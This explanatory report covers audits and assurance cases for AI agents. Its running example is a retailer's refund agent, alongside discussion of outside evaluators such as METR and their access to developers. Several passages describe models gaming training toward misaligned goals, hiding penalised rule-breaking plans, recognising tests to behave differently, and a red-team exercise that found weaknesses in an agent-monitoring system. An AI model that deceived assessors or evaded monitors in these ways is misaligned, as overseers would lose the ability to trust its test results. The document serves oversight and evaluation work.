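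A deliberately simple scoring method shows how this can happen. Suppose the retailer is 95% confident in each of five subclaims and multiplies those figures to get a score of 77% for the top claim. If a colleague then splits one subclaim into three more precise ones, each also at 95%, the score falls to 70%, even though the evidence hasn't changed and the argument is clearer. With a pass mark of 75%, the retailer would have a reason to keep its argument vague.

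These results are evidence against scoring a whole argument, but not against using statistics for a single claim. The bound on the rate of bad refunds comes from a stated sampling method, so an assessor can check it. No comparable method yields a figure such as 95% confidence that managers treat test cases as real ones.

Language models could do some of the reading. Yu and colleagues turned established review criteria into formal rules, wrote prompts from them, and had four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) review assurance cases from health care, the car industry and computing. The researchers rated the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. Most of the models reviewed fairly well, but they sometimes invented problems or made comments too general to act on. Yu and colleagues conclude that people still have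 to refine the reviews.

Developers have since released much stronger models, so the ranking is out of date. The choice of measures is a more lasting limitation. A review can be coherent and informative and still miss the flaw that matters, and none of the three measures is the share of known flaws that a model found. The retailer could measure that share by planting ten flaws in a copy of its own case. If a model finds eight and also reports 30 problems that aren't real, somebody has to read 38 comments to identify the eight real flaws, and will still miss the other two.

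### Independence and access

A capable reviewer may still lack independence from the project or access to enough of the evidence. The retailer can address both problems for its own agent by appointing a reviewer from outside the project and giving them the logs. It can't do either for the model it rents, so it relies on whoever has assessed the vendor.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit of a leading AI developer provides:

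| Level | What the auditors can conclude | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best of current practice; recommended as a baseline |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
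| AAL-3 | The same range of risks, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditors in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

The levels let buyers ask how thoroughly a vendor was audited, which is more useful than asking only whether it was audited. An AAL-1 auditor could honestly reach a favourable conclusion from records the company selected. Many of the proposal's authors come from organisations that would do this work, including METR, Apollo Research and the company behind AIUC-1. Their experience is relevant, but they would benefit if audits became standard.

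Outsiders need more than a developer's word because they can't check the evidence themselves. *We need 3rd party training run assessments* gives the example of a claim that no intermediate version of a model was gaming its training in pursuit of a badly misaligned goal. The supporting evidence is too sensitive to publish, so others would have little reason to trust even a competent assessment by the developer. Apollo Research (2026) adds that assessors need *white-box access*, meaning access to a model's internal workings, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

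#### METR's proposal

METR published its own proposal, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, on 14 October 2026. It has three parts. The alignment part covers a developer's internal incidents and whether training may have hidden evidence of worse misalignment. The control part covers whether agents inside the company could do serious harm without getting caught. The last part covers how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

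Hidden evidence makes a fall in incidents hard to interpret. If a developer penalises a model whenever it writes down a plan to break a rule, the model may stop making such plans, or may just stop writing them down. An assessor can't tell which happened from the latest model's clean record alone, but has a better chance with access to what the developer penalised and what earlier versions did.

According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, METR wants developers to allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and be open about redactions and limits on access. Private interviews matter because an engineer is unlikely to say in front of a manager that a test was skipped.

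Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public. Anthropic is planning three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest need its approval to publish. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking considerable control over what reviewers published.

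OpenAI's terms, by contrast, bar Apollo from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, thezvi reports. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects against publishing one employee's misunderstanding, but it also gives OpenAI some control over the evidence that is hardest to get any other way.

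#### How access has worked so far

Redaction can leave readers unable to judge whether the data support a report's conclusion, as with a METR report of 5 November. Four researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that progress there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic removed the most important evidence as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

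Access can also influence an assessor in less visible ways. METR says in its pilot assessment, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, that it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions but wants clearer standards for what companies must disclose.

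METR takes no payment for its assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models. This meets much of the definition in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), under which evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. But METR still needs the company to give it access, and Mother Jones reports that critics therefore doubt it can act as a check. A regulator with a legal right of entry would not have this problem.

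Companies also have good reasons to limit access. METR's *Updates* page records two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, consulted 39 experts to produce a matrix of types of access and the risks each creates. An assessor who only sends questions to a model can leak much less than one who holds a copy of it.

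Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks the discussion of auditing is ahead of the science. Cotra works at METR but writes in a personal capacity. Companies rarely make structured claims that an auditor could verify or refute, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model would undermine human control. Even an auditor with complete access would therefore have to rely on judgement, which readers can't check. This objection is strong for claims about a model's goals, but weaker for claims about isolation or monitoring. For example, in an exercise whose results METR published on 22 October, one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. They found several new weaknesses without having to determine the agents' goals.

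Timing is a further limit for the retailer. METR published its two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November. By then it had already published an evaluation of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. A retailer that replaces its model every four months should check each assessment's model version, scope, date and redactions.

### Who counts as an auditor

The AI developers that signed the voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026 agreed to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators, with an independent board committee overseeing the findings. Desai (2026) objects in *Schellman CEO* that the accord leaves out who is qualified to do an assessment, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality.

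Avani Desai's criticism seems right, although she runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, and would gain from a rule that assessors need accreditation. Anthropic wrote its own definition of independence, and OpenAI and Anthropic have given their assessors different rights to publish. A buyer who reads only that both companies use "independent evaluators" would not learn either fact.

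Desai's tests for a report are useful to the retailer whatever happens to the accord. The assessor should not have helped to design the controls, because a firm that built the payment check has a reason to find that it works. The assessor should also disclose commercial ties before starting and state what the assessment excluded. She also reports that the American accountants' body, the AICPA, now offers an examination of a company's controls together with AIUC-1 certification. This may suit a retailer that can't find one firm with experience of both auditing and AI.

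State legislators have been considering who may audit AI systems. In California, AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would create a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register makes auditors easier to identify and report, but it doesn't ensure that they are competent. A 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI developers.

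Federal law could still override state rules. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi discusses a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would have displaced significant parts of state law, and considers it not clearly better than passing nothing. Brundage and colleagues would go further than a register and set up an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could revoke accreditation. Mother Jones reports that organisations such as METR currently get access at the companies' discretion.

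### When to reopen approval

Brundage and colleagues point out that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the assumptions and conditions it depends on, and to lapse automatically when an important one fails. For the refund agent, the approval should name at least these events:

| Event | Example | What to re-examine first |
|---|---|---|
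| New model | The vendor releases its next version | Every claim that depends on the model's judgement |
| New tool or permission | The agent can issue gift cards | The list of hazards, and every limit that the new route might avoid |
| New user group | Business customers who return 200 mugs at a time | Whether the test tasks still resemble live ones |
| Incident or near miss | The payment check blocks 12 refunds in a month | How the agent came to attempt them |
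| Failed assumption | A courier has been entering delivery dates late | Every claim that uses a delivery date, including past test results |

The last row matters because a failed assumption can invalidate old evidence as well as the forecast for next month. If the scorers used the courier's dates, they may have marked late returns as valid, so the test may only have appeared clean.

Some changes happen too gradually to trigger a review. Suppose late returns grow from 2% of cases to 6% over a year. Each month looks much like the one before, but by December the agent is handling three times the share of difficult cases that it faced in the test. The retailer should therefore compare each month with the test set rather than the previous month, and give the approval an expiry date in case these comparisons miss a change.

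When approval is reopened, the agent can keep working during the investigation if the doubt concerns minor, reversible mistakes. If it concerns a serious or irreversible harm, the retailer should suspend the permission before investigating. The retailer should name one person on each shift who may suspend payments without calling a meeting. It can agree in advance on how to handle small changes, as a medical device maker does in a predetermined change control plan. Several small changes in a month should still trigger a full review, since each team may know about only one of them.

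### Machine-readable claims and tracked assumptions

People forget to check expiry conditions, so two recent proposals would give part of the job to software. Zhao, in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, describes the Composable Assurance Framework (CAF), which turns each safety result into a record with six parts. For the refund agent's main test, they might be:

- **Property:** rate of unauthorised refunds.
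- **Description:** a sentence explaining the property to people.
- **Metric:** the number found by independent scorers in complete test tasks.
- **Value:** 0 in 30,000.
- **Evidence:** a link to the logs, and a *hash* of the item tested, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the item.
- **Context:** the model version, instructions, tools and permissions.

Before each release, software compares the records with the company's policy and blocks the release if any record is missing or falls short. Zhao reports a prototype and a case study in which the software blocked releases that broke the policy. These results show that software can enforce such a policy, but they don't show whether the policy is a good one.

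Zhao also sets out how results carry over when components change or combine. A claim may have to change type. For example, the claim that training data contain no personal details is either true or false, but a model can memorise parts of its training data, so the claim about the model becomes a measure of how well it resists attacks that try to reveal those data. A claim can also depend on other claims, as in one of Zhao's examples, where a question-answering system counts as truthful only if its data are accurate and it retrieves the right documents.

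The rule for combining parallel components needs more care, because taking the lower of two scores can overstate how robust the pair is. Zhao gives the example of two models that vote, with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6, and suggests that a conservative rule would give the pair 0.6. If the pair succeeds only when both models are right, and they fail on different inputs, then the first fails on 20% of inputs and the second on another 40%, so the pair succeeds on only 40%. An automatic rule with this flaw would repeat the error in every release.

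Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, starts from the position that nobody will fully understand an agentic system, and asks what would make a partial understanding accountable. Dykstra, of the defence research company RTX BBN Technologies, gives six conditions:

- a bounded scope with explicit assumptions
- evidence that others can inspect
- a responsible person
- a visible record of what remains unknown
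- a way to act on the information
- maintenance as the system changes

Dykstra thinks software agents need this more than human colleagues do because responsibility doesn't attach to them by default. They also work faster than reviewers can follow, and they tend to sound equally sure whether or not they have good grounds.

One resulting design principle is to track each assumption together with the events that would invalidate it. Dykstra proposes measuring *invalidation latency*, in effect the delay between an assumption failing and the system's owners treating it as failed. If the vendor changed the model on Monday and the retailer suspended its approval on Wednesday, the latency would be two days, or about 1,300 tasks.

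The two proposals differ most in how they handle changes that the company using the system can't see. CAF works well for a company that holds its own model, because any alteration changes the hash. The retailer can't hash a model on the vendor's computers, so it can record only the version name. If the vendor changed the model but kept the name, CAF's record would still match and the gate would stay open. Dykstra's approach would list "the name changes whenever the model does" as an assumption and require some way of noticing when it fails.

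The retailer already runs a fixed set of tasks every day for this purpose. If the set has 200 tasks and a hidden change alters the outcome of 1% of tasks, the retailer has an 87% chance of seeing a difference on the first day. If the change alters 1 task in 1,000, the chance is 18%. These figures assume that the agent otherwise gives the same result each time, which isn't always true. The retailer could sensibly use both a CAF-style gate for releases it controls and tracked assumptions for everything it can't inspect.

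### Replacing the refund agent's model

Suppose the vendor gives 90 days' notice that it will withdraw the current model. The retailer opens its matrix and reads down the column that states when evidence expires:

| Row | Does the new model end the evidence? | Work required |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 task in 10,000 ends in an unauthorised refund | Yes | 29,956 clean, independent tasks |
| The agent escalates fewer than 5% of the refunds it could have paid | Yes | Score escalations in the same test |
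| Refunds on one order never exceed $200 without a manager's code | No | None |
| The agent cannot delete customer accounts | No, if permissions are unchanged | Confirm the permissions |
| Managers reject a measured share of planted errors | No; the row expires when the approval procedure changes | None |
| Every refund has a matching parcel within 14 days, or someone investigates | No | None |

This takes ten minutes and is mostly right. The assurance case takes longer, because someone has to ask of each statement whether it would still be true with a different model:

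| Statement | Status with the new model | Work required |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 The payment system enforces the $200 limit | Stands | Check that the new model adds no other way to pay |
| 1.2 Other unauthorised refunds are rare in the test | Fails | Repeat the test |
| 1.2.1 Scorers recognise an unauthorised refund | Doubtful | Plant bad refunds with explanations written by the new model |
| 1.3.1 The tested agent matches the live one | Fails | Compare new configuration records |
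| 1.3.2 Test messages resemble live ones | Doubtful | Compare with the latest month; write new dishonest messages |
| 1.3.3 Managers treat test cases as real ones | Doubtful | Plant new errors in the managers' queue |
| Assumption A: order records are correct | Stands | None |
| Assumption B: the name changes with the model | Stands, but applies to a new name | Record fresh results for the daily set |

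The top claim lapses until the retailer has redone the statements beneath it. The two forms give the same result for the payment limit and the main test, but not for the managers. Their row in the matrix stays valid because it expires only when the people change, yet their 85% detection rate comes from summaries that the old model wrote. If the new model writes more persuasive summaries and the rate falls to 60%, managers would approve eight of the month's 20 wrong recommendations instead of three. Adding "or the model" to the row's expiry condition would have prevented this gap. The assurance case makes the omission easier to notice, because the managers appear beneath the claim that the test predicts live work.

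The old defeaters also need new answers. Attacks that failed against the old model may work on the new one, so the testers should repeat the old attacks and write new ones. If the new model does better in the test, the retailer should check that it isn't just better at recognising tests, the point at issue between Anthropic and AISI in October. It can do this by again comparing escalation rates in test and live cases.

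The retailer should do the quickest checks first. Comparing configurations takes an hour and repeating the known attacks takes perhaps a day, and if either check fails, the retailer can skip the main test. Scoring that test's 30,000 tasks takes 1,000 hours, or about six weeks for five people, so it fits within the notice period if nothing goes wrong.

The retailer may be able to do the main test with less scoring by running the new model on the 30,000 cases it has already scored and using software to compare the outcomes. Whether a refund is unauthorised depends on the order, the amount and any manager's code, so scorers don't need to review an identical refund on the same case again. If 4% of outcomes differ, scorers have 1,200 tasks to read, which takes 40 hours. Managers must also decide the escalated cases again, because they will see new summaries. This method repeats any mistakes the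 first scorers made, uses older messages, and loses its value if engineers have adjusted the agent's instructions to suit those cases. The retailer should therefore add a few thousand fresh tasks and score them all.

If the vendor withdraws the old model before the work is finished, the assessor can grant a limited approval under which the new agent recommends refunds and people make every payment. At two minutes a case, 20,000 cases a month would take managers about 670 hours.
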